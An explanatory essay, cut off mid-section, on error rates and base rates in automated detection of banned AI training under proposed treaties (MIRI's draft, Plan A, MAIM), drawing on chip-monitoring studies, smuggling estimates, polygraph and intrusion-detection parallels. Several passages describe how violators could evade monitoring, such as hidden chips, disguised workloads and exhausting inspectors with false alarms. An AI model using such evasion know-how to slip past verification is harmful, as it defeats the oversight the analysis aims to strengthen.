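# Error rates and base rates in automated detection of prohibited AI development

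## What would an automated enforcer have to detect, and what counts as an error?

Automated detection of prohibited AI development is the use of sensors, records and software to find out whether anyone is building AI that a law or treaty forbids. No international ban of this kind is in force, but several groups have drafted one. Because rival states would each have a reason to cheat, the drafts depend on a verifier, a body, human or automated, that checks whether the parties keep the ban. The verifier errs if it accuses an operator (whoever runs the chips) that has kept the rules, or if it misses a violation.

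An AI model is a collection of up to trillions of numbers. Training sets those numbers by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting them along the way. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations it performs. Inference means using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference run on the same specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A chip that serves an ordinary chatbot can help train a prohibited model later the same day, and the two uses look much alike from outside the building.

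### Three proposals

The strictest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It would forbid every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of chips outside monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into better algorithms. A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor compliance through data-centre inspectors and national intelligence services. If they found a violation, members would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with any other means they had to disrupt the project. The upper limit is low enough to forbid the training of DeepSeek-R1,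 a publicly available Chinese model that the paper puts at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, but does not predict, a looser deal called "Plan A". Under it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to put off superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public, and let capabilities rise only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. Nearly all chips go into licensed data centres called "whitesites" (*Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan), and each country sends auditors into the other's. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the plan, calls the threat that backs up these audits "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning that either country can destroy the other's chips but would lose its own as a result.

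Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence that needs no treaty. It is modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would have to watch for such a bid through their own intelligence services, since no inspector has a right of entry. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Whether the threat of it would keep the peace is in dispute.

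A detector would face very different problems under these schemes. The number of operations in a training run is a physical quantity that could in principle be counted. Enforcing a ceiling on capability requires testing what a model can do. A bid for dominance is an intention, which a rival can only infer.

Most of the detection technology has also not been built. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who has read through the field, judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. On that view, better detectors matter mainly because they would allow the data centres to be turned back on.

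### Known chips and hidden chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the verifier's job into parts. The verifier must check that declared work, the computing an operator says its chips are doing, complies with the rules, and that known data centres are doing no undeclared work. It must also check that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips large enough to matter.

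At a known data centre, the verifier can monitor power draw and traffic between chips, examine snapshots of memory, and re-run a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes combining these methods into "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register, and together they establish that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

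If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is a plausible working speed, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a month, so the run would use less than 1% of its capacity. An enforcer could therefore miss the run if it accepted accounts that balance only to within 1%.

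To find hidden chips, the verifier has to rely on weaker evidence from satellite images, electricity consumption, sales records and informants. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than count on spotting secret buildings, because only a few firms make the chips, while many modest sites can train one model together over a network. Even a perfect chip register would miss some violations. At the speed assumed above, the 16 chips left unmonitored under MIRI's draft would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to pass 10²², the point at which a run requires approval. By design, chip monitoring would not catch violations of that size, so informants and intelligence services would have to detect them.

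The innocent activities that could be mistaken for violations also differ between the two tasks. At a known site, a detector has to distinguish forbidden training from both licensed training and unusual inference. A search for hidden sites has to distinguish covert projects (AI development that its owners conceal from the verifier) from every cryptocurrency mine and steelworks that draws a lot of power. An error rate measured on one task therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate on the other.

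### From a reading to an action

Several steps separate a sensor reading from any consequence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, examines whether the electric current feeding a GPU, the type of chip most used for AI, fits the work its operator has declared. A device takes a measurement by recording the current for a short time. Software turns the recording into a score, a number that rises as the fit gets worse. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises a flag, which marks a possible violation (when monitoring is continuous, the flag is called an alarm). The verifier then investigates by asking for logs, re-running a sample, and perhaps sending inspectors. Only after that should anyone decide on coercive action, which covers anything done to a target against its will, from a forced shutdown to a military strike.

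An "automated enforcer" might only flag suspected violations and leave the response to people, or it might cut the power itself. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest that any enforcement should require approval from several parties.

Investigation can clear an innocent operator who was flagged by mistake, but it does nothing about a violation that was never flagged. It doesn't always clear innocent operators, either. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That rule makes it harder for violators to escape by refusing, but it also makes an operator with legitimate military or commercial secrets look guilty once a faulty sensor has flagged it. Under MAIM, the investigation would consist of more spying, because the target has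 no duty to admit inspectors.

### The four outcomes

In a hypothetical example, a verifier judges each of 200 data centres once, at the end of a month, and 20 of them have broken the ban. That violation rate is far higher than is realistic, but the numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 18 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 27 |
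| No flag | 2 (false negatives) | 171 (true negatives) | 173 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are violations, 20 of 200, or 10%. The detection rate, called sensitivity in medicine and recall in computer science, is the share of violations that the system flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags, 9 of 180, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are violations, 18 of 27, or 67%.

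In this example, a third of the accusations are wrong even though the false-positive rate is 5%. People often confuse the two figures. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent data centres that are flagged. Someone deciding whether to act on a flag needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Precision also depends on the base rate, and drops steeply when violations are rare.

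The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if there is a violation than if there is none. If a detector flags 90% of violations and 5% of cases without one, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90% divided by 5%, or 18.

All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. The scores of guilty and innocent data centres overlap, since a disguised training run can resemble inference and some honest jobs resemble training. Wherever the verifier draws the line, some cases fall on the wrong side of it. Here are the same 200 data centres under three settings:

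| Threshold | Violations flagged (of 20) | Innocent flagged (of 180) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 36 | 36% |
| Middle | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| High | 12 | 1 | 92% |

Lowering the threshold catches the last two violators but also accuses 27 more innocent operators. If the threshold is raised instead, nearly all the innocent operators are cleared, but eight violators are missed. Moving the threshold can't reduce both errors at once, but a better measurement can, by separating the scores of violators from those of innocent operators more clearly.

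Operators who break the rules will also try to make their scores resemble those of compliant operators. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying a chip's work from outside signs such as power consumption will be difficult against a well-resourced state, but easier if the verifier gets temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labelled examples. A detection rate measured on operators who made no effort to hide is a poor guide to the rate for operators who do.

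### A rate of what?

The example counted one data centre over one month as a case. With a different definition of a case, the same false-positive rate can produce far more false flags. At 1% per data centre per month, the 180 innocent sites produce about two false flags a month. If the rate is 1% per ten-second window of readings from a single chip, each chip produces 3.6 false flags an hour, and a hall of 1,000 chips produces 86,400 a day, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

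*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* gives rates per window, per episode (which spans many windows), and per hour of declared work. A count of alarms per hour is a frequency, not a share of cases, so comparing it with a false-positive rate requires knowing how many cases an hour contains.

The choice of unit also affects the measured rate of missed violations. A system that flags only one in ten of the time windows containing prohibited training may still catch a training run that lasts for weeks, provided its misses do not all have the same cause. If ten sites train one model together, flagging one site gives a detection rate of 10% when counted by site and 100% when counted by violation.

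### When the reading is right and the flag is wrong

So far, an error has meant a wrong measurement of what the chips were doing. A detector can also measure this correctly and still fail to identify violations reliably, because it measures only a proxy for what the ban forbids. Monitoring under MIRI's draft begins by distinguishing training from inference, yet the draft permits small training runs without approval, permits medium ones with approval, and makes exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. If a detector correctly reports 100 training jobs and 97 of them turn out to be permitted, it has made no measurement error, but its precision as a detector of violations is 3%. A reliable list of authorised jobs would help raise that precision, but a more accurate sensor would not.

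The ban can be worded to close this gap, but doing so outlaws harmless training too. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two kinds of regime. One allows monitored chips to run only inference from permitted models. The other allows training within agreed limits, which is arguably harder to verify. Under the inference-only rule, any training on a monitored chip is a violation, so flagging harmless training is no longer a false positive. Lui notes that Plan A proposes to start with inference-only checks and move to verified training later.

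A model can also comply with the rule and still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues note that confirming a model used fewer than some number of operations does not settle whether the limit addresses the policy concern. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy" for risk. The relationship between size and risk also changes over time. MIRI's draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, so after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. A dangerous model trained within the limit is a failure of the rule rather than a false negative, which is a violation that goes unflagged.

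A detector's flags can be counted as right or wrong only where the rule is definite. *AI 2040* imagines that in 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators see no problem, American ones want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers no procedure for such disputes short of destroying each other's chips. It adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, while the warning sign for AI would be the verdict of experts who notoriously disagree. One of the plan's authors replied that handling disputes case by case, with research in the open, would still improve on the present. Even if it would, a flag on the Chinese company is neither a true positive nor a false one until somebody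 rules on whether the new method is forbidden. The same problem arises under MAIM, where each rival would decide for itself what counts as a "bid for dominance".

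## Why can an accurate detector be wrong about most of what it flags?

A detector's precision falls as violations become rarer, even when its error rates stay the same. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect.

### Odds before and after a flag

V stands for a violation, N for an innocent case and F for a flag. P(V) is the base rate. P(F | V), the probability of a flag given a violation, is the detection rate, and P(F | N) is the false-positive rate. The unknown is the precision, P(V | F), which is the probability that a flagged case is a violation.

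Some cases are violations that the detector flags, and there are two ways to work out their share of the total. One is to take the share of cases that are violations and multiply it by the share of violations that get a flag. The other is to take the share of cases that get a flag and multiply it by the share of flags that are violations. Both give the same number:

P(F) × P(V | F) = P(V) × P(F | V)

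The same reasoning for innocent cases gives:

P(F) × P(N | F) = P(N) × P(F | N)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(F):

P(V | F) / P(N | F) = [P(V) / P(N)] × [P(F | V) / P(F | N)]

The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. So the left-hand side is the odds of a violation once the flag has gone up, the first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio:

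odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

In the earlier example of 200 data centres, the odds before a flag were 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives odds of 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is the precision of two-thirds shown in the table of outcomes. A flag from this detector always multiplies the odds by 18, but if the odds were very low before the flag, they can still be low after it.

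### One detector at five base rates

A published detector shows how small. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained software to judge from a chip's routine readings of power, temperature and memory use whether the chip is training a model. On runs that the software had not seen before, it flagged 98.9% of training and 3.06% of everything else. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. Under an inference-only rule, which makes any training a violation, precision depends on the base rate as follows:

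| Base rate | Odds before a flag | Odds after a flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 3.1 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 309 | 0.3% |

The bottom row is easier to understand as a count. Of 10,000 sites, one is violating the ban, and the detector almost certainly flags it. It also flags 3.06% of the 9,999 innocent sites, which comes to 306. The detector therefore judges 9,694 of the 10,000 sites correctly (97%), yet 306 of the 307 sites it flags (99.7%) are innocent. This happens because nearly all the sites are innocent, so even a 3% error rate produces far more false flags than there are violating sites.

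The published rates are for 30-second windows of readings, not sites, so this use of them is only an illustration. A month of monitoring yields 86,400 such windows for every chip. The base rates in the table are assumptions.

By the same formula, precision reaches one half when the likelihood ratio equals the odds against a violation. When violations are rare, this requires a false-positive rate of roughly the base rate. At 1 violation in 10,000 sites, the detector could flag only about 1 innocent site in 10,000, some 300 times fewer than it does now. Catching more violations would hardly help, because even perfect detection would raise the likelihood ratio only from 32.3 to 32.7. A stricter threshold that caught just half of the violations but flagged only 1 innocent site in 10,000 would have a likelihood ratio of 5,000 and a precision of one third.

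Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low threshold instead, accepting more false positives in order to catch every run. That may be the right choice if a missed run would be catastrophic. But the detector already catches 98.9% of training, so a lower threshold could catch at most another 1.1%. If catching the rest doubled the false-positive rate, the list of flagged sites would grow from 307 to 613.

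### Why precision in a test does not carry over

Rahman and Tajdari also report a precision of 97.39%, which is the chance that a flag is right in their test set. But training was common in that set, making up 867 of the 1,404 runs and about 54% of the windows, as calculated from the published rates. This puts the test near the top row of the table.

Building a test set this way is reasonable, because researchers need plenty of violations to measure a detection rate, and a test set with a realistic share of them might need 10,000 runs to include one. The resulting precision misleads only when someone assumes it will hold in real use. Precision depends on the base rate in the test set, so the figure means little to a reader who doesn't know that rate.

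Probability scores have the same defect, but it is harder to spot. The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, which Rahman and Tajdari describe as calibrated. This means that nine in ten windows with a score of 90% really are training. Suppose half of the windows used for calibration were training. The prior odds were then even, so a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only 1 window in 1,000 is training, the same score gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability below 1%. A verifier who set the threshold at 90% and expected nine in ten borderline flags to be right would overestimate that share by a factor of about 100. In principle, the verifier can correct a score by dividing its odds by the odds of training in the calibration set and multiplying by the odds in the field, but this requires knowing the odds in the field.

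Detection rates and false-positive rates carry over to new settings better, because neither depends on the base rate. They still depend on what the violators and the innocent are doing. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that real data centres run a wider variety of work than they tested, including inference for many users at once and large data-processing jobs. If some of that work looks like training, the false-positive rate will be higher than 3.06%. If it doubled, the likelihood ratio would halve, and so would the already low precision at the bottom of the table.

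### From one chip to a fleet

The earlier example of a hall of 1,000 chips used an invented error rate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports a measured one, from a monitor on a single H200 that raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This happened even though the monitor sounded an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong, a rule meant to suppress stray readings. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or three every second.

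This multiplication assumes that every chip has its own monitor, that every monitor behaves like the one on that H200, and that the verifier counts each alarm separately. It does not assume that alarms on different chips are independent. If a software update disturbed thousands of chips at once, the alarms could arrive in a burst followed by days of quiet, with the same hourly average. An inspectorate might find a burst with one cause much easier to deal with than a steady stream with thousands of causes.

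The alarm rate is the weakest part of the estimate because it comes from a single alarm. That alarm came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The rate while the chip is serving a model matters most, because operators buy these chips to keep them busy, but it is also the rate the experiment measured least well. The monitor raised no alarms during serving, but it watched less than half an hour of it, so the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 busy chips would produce 630,000 alarms an hour.

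A rule that flags a chip if it has raised any alarm gets worse the longer monitoring lasts. At one alarm per 8.8 hours, an innocent chip would raise about 80 alarms in a month. Over that month, the rule would flag every violator the monitor could detect, but also practically every innocent chip. Its likelihood ratio would be about 1, so a flag would carry almost no information, even though the sensor is good. A useful rule would have to use something else, such as how long the alarms last or how many neighbouring chips raise them together.

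### Psychological tests, computer intruders and spies

Other fields faced this problem long before anyone thought of monitoring AI chips. In psychology, the standard reference is Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). Psychologists at the time were using test scores to classify patients and predict their outcomes. Meehl and Rosen argued that such a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. If 95% of patients do not have a condition, for instance, a psychologist who never diagnoses it is right 95% of the time, so a test must be right more often than that. Nobody could tell whether most published tests met this standard, because base rates were "virtually never reported".

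The detector in the table fails this standard when violations are rare. A verifier that never flagged anything would classify 9,999 of the 10,000 sites correctly, compared with 9,694 for the detector. The detector does better only if more than about 3% of sites are violators. I think this is a better argument against counting correct decisions than against the detector, since the verifier that never flags anything misses the only violation. Counting all errors equally makes sense only if they are equally harmful.

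According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that psychologists tended to confuse the probability of a sign given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. Many later experiments found that people ignored base rates in hypothetical cases. In other experiments people made some use of base rates, but only when the experimenter supplied them, and then even irrelevant ones swayed their judgement. Giving an official a base rate therefore does not guarantee a sound decision, particularly if the rate is for some other kind of case.

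Computer security offers a closer parallel, because software there also searches a huge volume of innocent activity for a few hostile acts. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office network that generates a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, which still sounds low, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine.

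In this example, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the precision at the stricter setting only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms, and that designers should judge the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to catch. Several detectors in the published evaluations of the time had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for the imagined office. A few came close to the requirement, though Axelsson doubted how far those results would generalise. In one large evaluation for the US military, detection fell sharply when the attacks were new. False alarms did not rise, and Axelsson suspected that this was because the innocent traffic had not changed between the data used to build the detectors and the data used to test them.

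Axelsson's figures also depend on the choice of unit. Axelsson counts ten log records as one event, so the million records give 100,000 chances to raise a false alarm. The paper concedes that different detectors and different kinds of intrusion would need different units.

The case that most resembles an AI ban, with rare violators who are trying to hide, is the search for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered whether US agencies should screen their employees with polygraphs, which record signs such as heart rate while a person answers questions. It worked through a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies, with the threshold at two different levels:

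| Threshold | Spies who fail (of 10) | Loyal employees who fail (of 9,990) | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| High, to spare the innocent | 2 | 39 | 5% |

At the low threshold, investigators would have to find 8 spies among the 1,606 people who failed. At the high threshold, a failed test is ten times stronger as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 51 instead of 5, but 8 of the 10 spies pass and 95% of those who fail are still loyal. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, no threshold lets a test of this quality catch most spies without flagging far more loyal people. These counts assume a level of accuracy that the real test may not reach, since the National Research Council judged the evidence on polygraphs "scanty and scientifically weak".

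The report helped change how the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, used polygraphs. At a U.S. Senate hearing, one speaker estimated that giving polygraph tests to 20,000 employees under the existing rules would send about 3,000 innocent people to further review. The speaker still saw a use for the tests where a counterintelligence team had already found evidence against a particular person. In October 2006 the department stopped screening people without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

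Bayes' theorem explains why that change makes sense. Evidence against a person raises the odds, before any test, that they are a spy. If 1 in 10 of the people under suspicion were spies, the polygraph at its low threshold would be right about 36% of those who failed, compared with 0.5% when everyone takes it. The test's error rates would be the same, but a larger share of the people tested would be spies. Similarly, a flag on a data centre with unexplained chip purchases is far more likely to be correct than a flag on a site picked at random.

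### What a low-precision flag is good for

A detector with a precision of 0.3% can still be useful. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a flag from Rahman and Tajdari's detector raises the probability of a violation from 0.01% to 0.32%, which is still small but 32 times higher. To have a 98.9% chance of finding the one guilty site among 10,000, inspectors would need to visit the 307 flagged sites, compared with 9,890 sites chosen at random.

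How useful such a detector is depends on what the verifier does after a flag. Requesting logs takes little effort, so 306 unnecessary requests may be acceptable if they help find one violation. If a second check were just as good at telling guilty sites from innocent ones and made its errors independently, a site that failed both would have about a 9% chance of being guilty. But if a flag cut the power automatically, the system would shut down 306 innocent sites for every guilty one it stopped. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly.

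The absence of a flag is also evidence. If the detector misses only 1.1% of violations, not flagging a site divides the odds of a violation there by about 88. But if violators disguised their work well enough to halve the detection rate, a flag would still multiply the odds by 16, while the absence of one would only halve them. Most unflagged sites would still be innocent because most sites are, so a long run of correct all-clears does not prove that the detector works.

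People's tolerance for false alarms also limits how many weak flags a system can usefully issue. Even a quick second check helps only if somebody does it, and Axelsson doubted that people would. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson thought a security officer might come to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection at the time, and an inspectorate with a legal duty to follow up might be more diligent. But attackers have long counted on alarms being ignored. An old piece of security lore advises burglars to strike during normal working hours, when the guards have grown used to false alarms. An operator planning a forbidden training run could similarly run odd but permitted jobs until inspectors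 stopped hurrying to investigate.

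## How common would violations be, and how could anyone know?

No ban on AI development is in force, so there is no record of violations from which to estimate a base rate. The nearest evidence comes from nuclear treaties, the smuggling of AI chips into China, and a model of how many chips a state could hide. Would-be violators also respond to how they are inspected, so a base rate measured under one inspection system may not hold under another.

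### One violation, several base rates

The base rate of violations depends on what the verifier counts. Suppose the United States and China sign a ban, and China hides chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. The totals below are derived from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents made up about 3% of the world's stock of computing power and a third of China's at the end of 2025.

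| What is counted | In violation | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to the treaty | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Computing power in China | 100,000 | about 2 million | 5% |
| Computing power worldwide | 100,000 | about 22 million | 0.5% |
| Declared data centres | 0 | all of them | 0% |

The last row matters most to an inspector, because if the forbidden work happens at a hidden site, every flag at a declared site is false, however good the sensors are.

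The totals are uncertain too. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (the general name for chips like the H100) and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025. The Chinese figure is more than double the one in the table, partly because it counts all chips equally and many of China's are weaker than an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found that estimates varied so much that it urged the US government to monitor cloud companies more closely.

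Sites and companies are harder to count than chips because someone has to decide how large a cluster must be to qualify, and jobs are harder still. A big data centre may run thousands of jobs in a day, while a forbidden training run could be a single job that lasts for weeks, so the base rate per job would be far lower than the rate per site. The verifier so needs a base rate in the same unit as the detector's error rates, covering the same places over the same length of time.

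### The nuclear record

Nuclear arms control provides the longest record of monitoring states for secret weapons work. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three kinds of agreement: those that stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, those that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, and it detected all of the known attempts at serious violation, of which there were at most a few.

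Earlier and weaker systems did worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, at first concentrated on facilities that states declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while under inspection. Baker reports that every such programme was discovered or abandoned before the state had a bomb.

One could try to estimate a base rate from this record. Roughly 185 states, all but ten of the world's total, have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. If five of them had broken that promise over 50 years (a number chosen only to show the arithmetic), that would be 2.7% of states, or one new violation for every 1,850 years that a state spent under the treaty. A verifier would use the first figure to judge whether a country has ever cheated, and the second to judge whether it has started to cheat this year.

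The record is weaker evidence about detection rates than it seems. Three catches in three attempts would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level, since a system with that rate would catch three in a row 5% of the time. A list of known attempts also leaves out any that nobody discovered, so a list on which the system caught everything is partly to be expected whether or not the system works.

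Violations that inspectors miss can still come to light later through spies, defectors or war, and some failures of the weaker IAEA system did become known. If the stronger systems had missed many weapons programmes, some would probably have surfaced by now. The absence of such discoveries is decent evidence that large violations were rare under strong verification. It is weaker evidence about AI, because uranium and plutonium are scarce and give off radiation, whereas companies buy AI chips by the million for ordinary business.

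### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have been evading the restrictions on a large scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. The total was nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made for itself.

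Epoch lists 12 alleged diverters, ranging from a college student to employees of the server maker Supermicro. Two cases, those involving Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 89% of the listed computing power. Neither set of allegations is proven, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. But if the list is roughly right, a detector that found only those two cases would catch 17% of the cases and about 89% of the computing power.

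Epoch estimated total smuggling from alleged smuggling by guessing what share is detected. The main text gives a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives the top of the range as 60%. Epoch based this guess on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments.

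The estimated total depends heavily on this guess because it is calculated by dividing by the detection rate. If the 300,000 were all real, the total would be 375,000 if they represented 80% of the smuggling and 3 million if they represented 10%. Epoch also discounts for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, which lowers the estimate.

Epoch made a second estimate from the buyers' side. It multiplied the number of chip dealers in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell, then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the tally of diversions. Epoch combined the two into its headline figure of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates agree, but both ranges are so wide that agreement was almost guaranteed. Epoch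 also calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with a 90% range that starts at 290,000.

Investigators' findings also depend on where they look. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, identified 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments totaling about $13.4 million. The Financial Times had reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in a few months of 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

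The same bias would affect any base rate that a verifier drew from its own files. Suppose inspectors have confirmed three violations among 10,000 sites. The true number is probably about four if they catch eight violations in ten, and about 30 if they catch one in ten. The files would look the same in both cases, because missed violators are recorded as innocent. Those records also distort the measured error rates, because when a detector flags a real violator and the investigation wrongly clears it, the verifier counts a false positive. A verifier that trusted its low base rate might investigate fewer flags, find fewer violations and take that as confirmation that violations are rare.

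Smuggling figures can't be applied directly to an AI ban. They show that hundreds of thousands of chips can probably reach a country against another country's wishes, but not how many of those chips train anything a treaty would forbid, since a smuggled chip may be used only to answer customers' questions. Selling the chips is also legal inside China. If China signed a treaty, its government would be obliged to stop such trade, but it might organise the trade instead.

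### How much could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project models that last possibility in the covert projects supplement to its Plan A. The model assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before its deal with the United States takes effect, that China runs the diversion well, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies well. It estimates the share of the world's AI computing power that China could have hidden when the deal begins without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4%.

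The result depends heavily on those inputs. China could divert more if it had a longer head start or if American enforcement were careless. The result also depends on the word "unambiguous", because the United States might have strong but inconclusive evidence of a diversion that the model counts as successful. A verifier willing to act on suspicion would catch some of these projects but would also accuse some innocent parties.

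In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The model's median is about 1.5 million before allowing for detection, while the covert project in the scenario has about 500,000. At the H100 working speed assumed earlier, 500,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 83 minutes.

Smugglers may already have moved more than that. Epoch's central estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, when the world's stock was about a ninth of what the scenario expects for 2029. As a share of the stock, past smuggling (3%) is above the top of the Plan A interval. Smuggling under Plan A could be lower because the plan assumes strong enforcement and covers one year, whereas export controls were patchily enforced over several years. If that assumption is too optimistic, the smuggling record suggests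 that the interval is too low.

These percentages describe how large a hidden project could be if China attempted one, not how likely China is to attempt one. The base rate a search team would face could be much higher than these percentages. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the plan, puts about 99% of AI computing power in large data centres that states could declare. If that held in 2029, about 2 million H100-equivalents would be elsewhere for innocent reasons. Adding a covert project of 500,000 would make one in five undeclared chips illegal, compared with one in 400 chips worldwide. The share of undeclared sites that were illegal would be far lower, since the innocent chips would be scattered among many small owners.

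The model covers only chip diversion. In the scenario, the verifier has further chances to find a project while it runs, and by 2040 verification relies partly on lie detectors much better than today's. In *Plan A*, a follow-up on open research questions, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### Violators respond to the detector

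Inspection rules can change the base rate of violations, because potential violators can read them and change their plans. The discussion so far has treated the base rate as fixed, like the share of people with a disease, which doesn't fall because a clinic buys a better test. Game theorists have studied the consequences of this difference since the early days of arms control.

In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), the RAND Corporation mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed the problem of an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods in which a violator could cheat. The smallest interesting case has two months, one inspection and a violator who can cheat once. The violator gains 1 by cheating undetected, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 for complying. It knows whether the inspector has already used the inspection.

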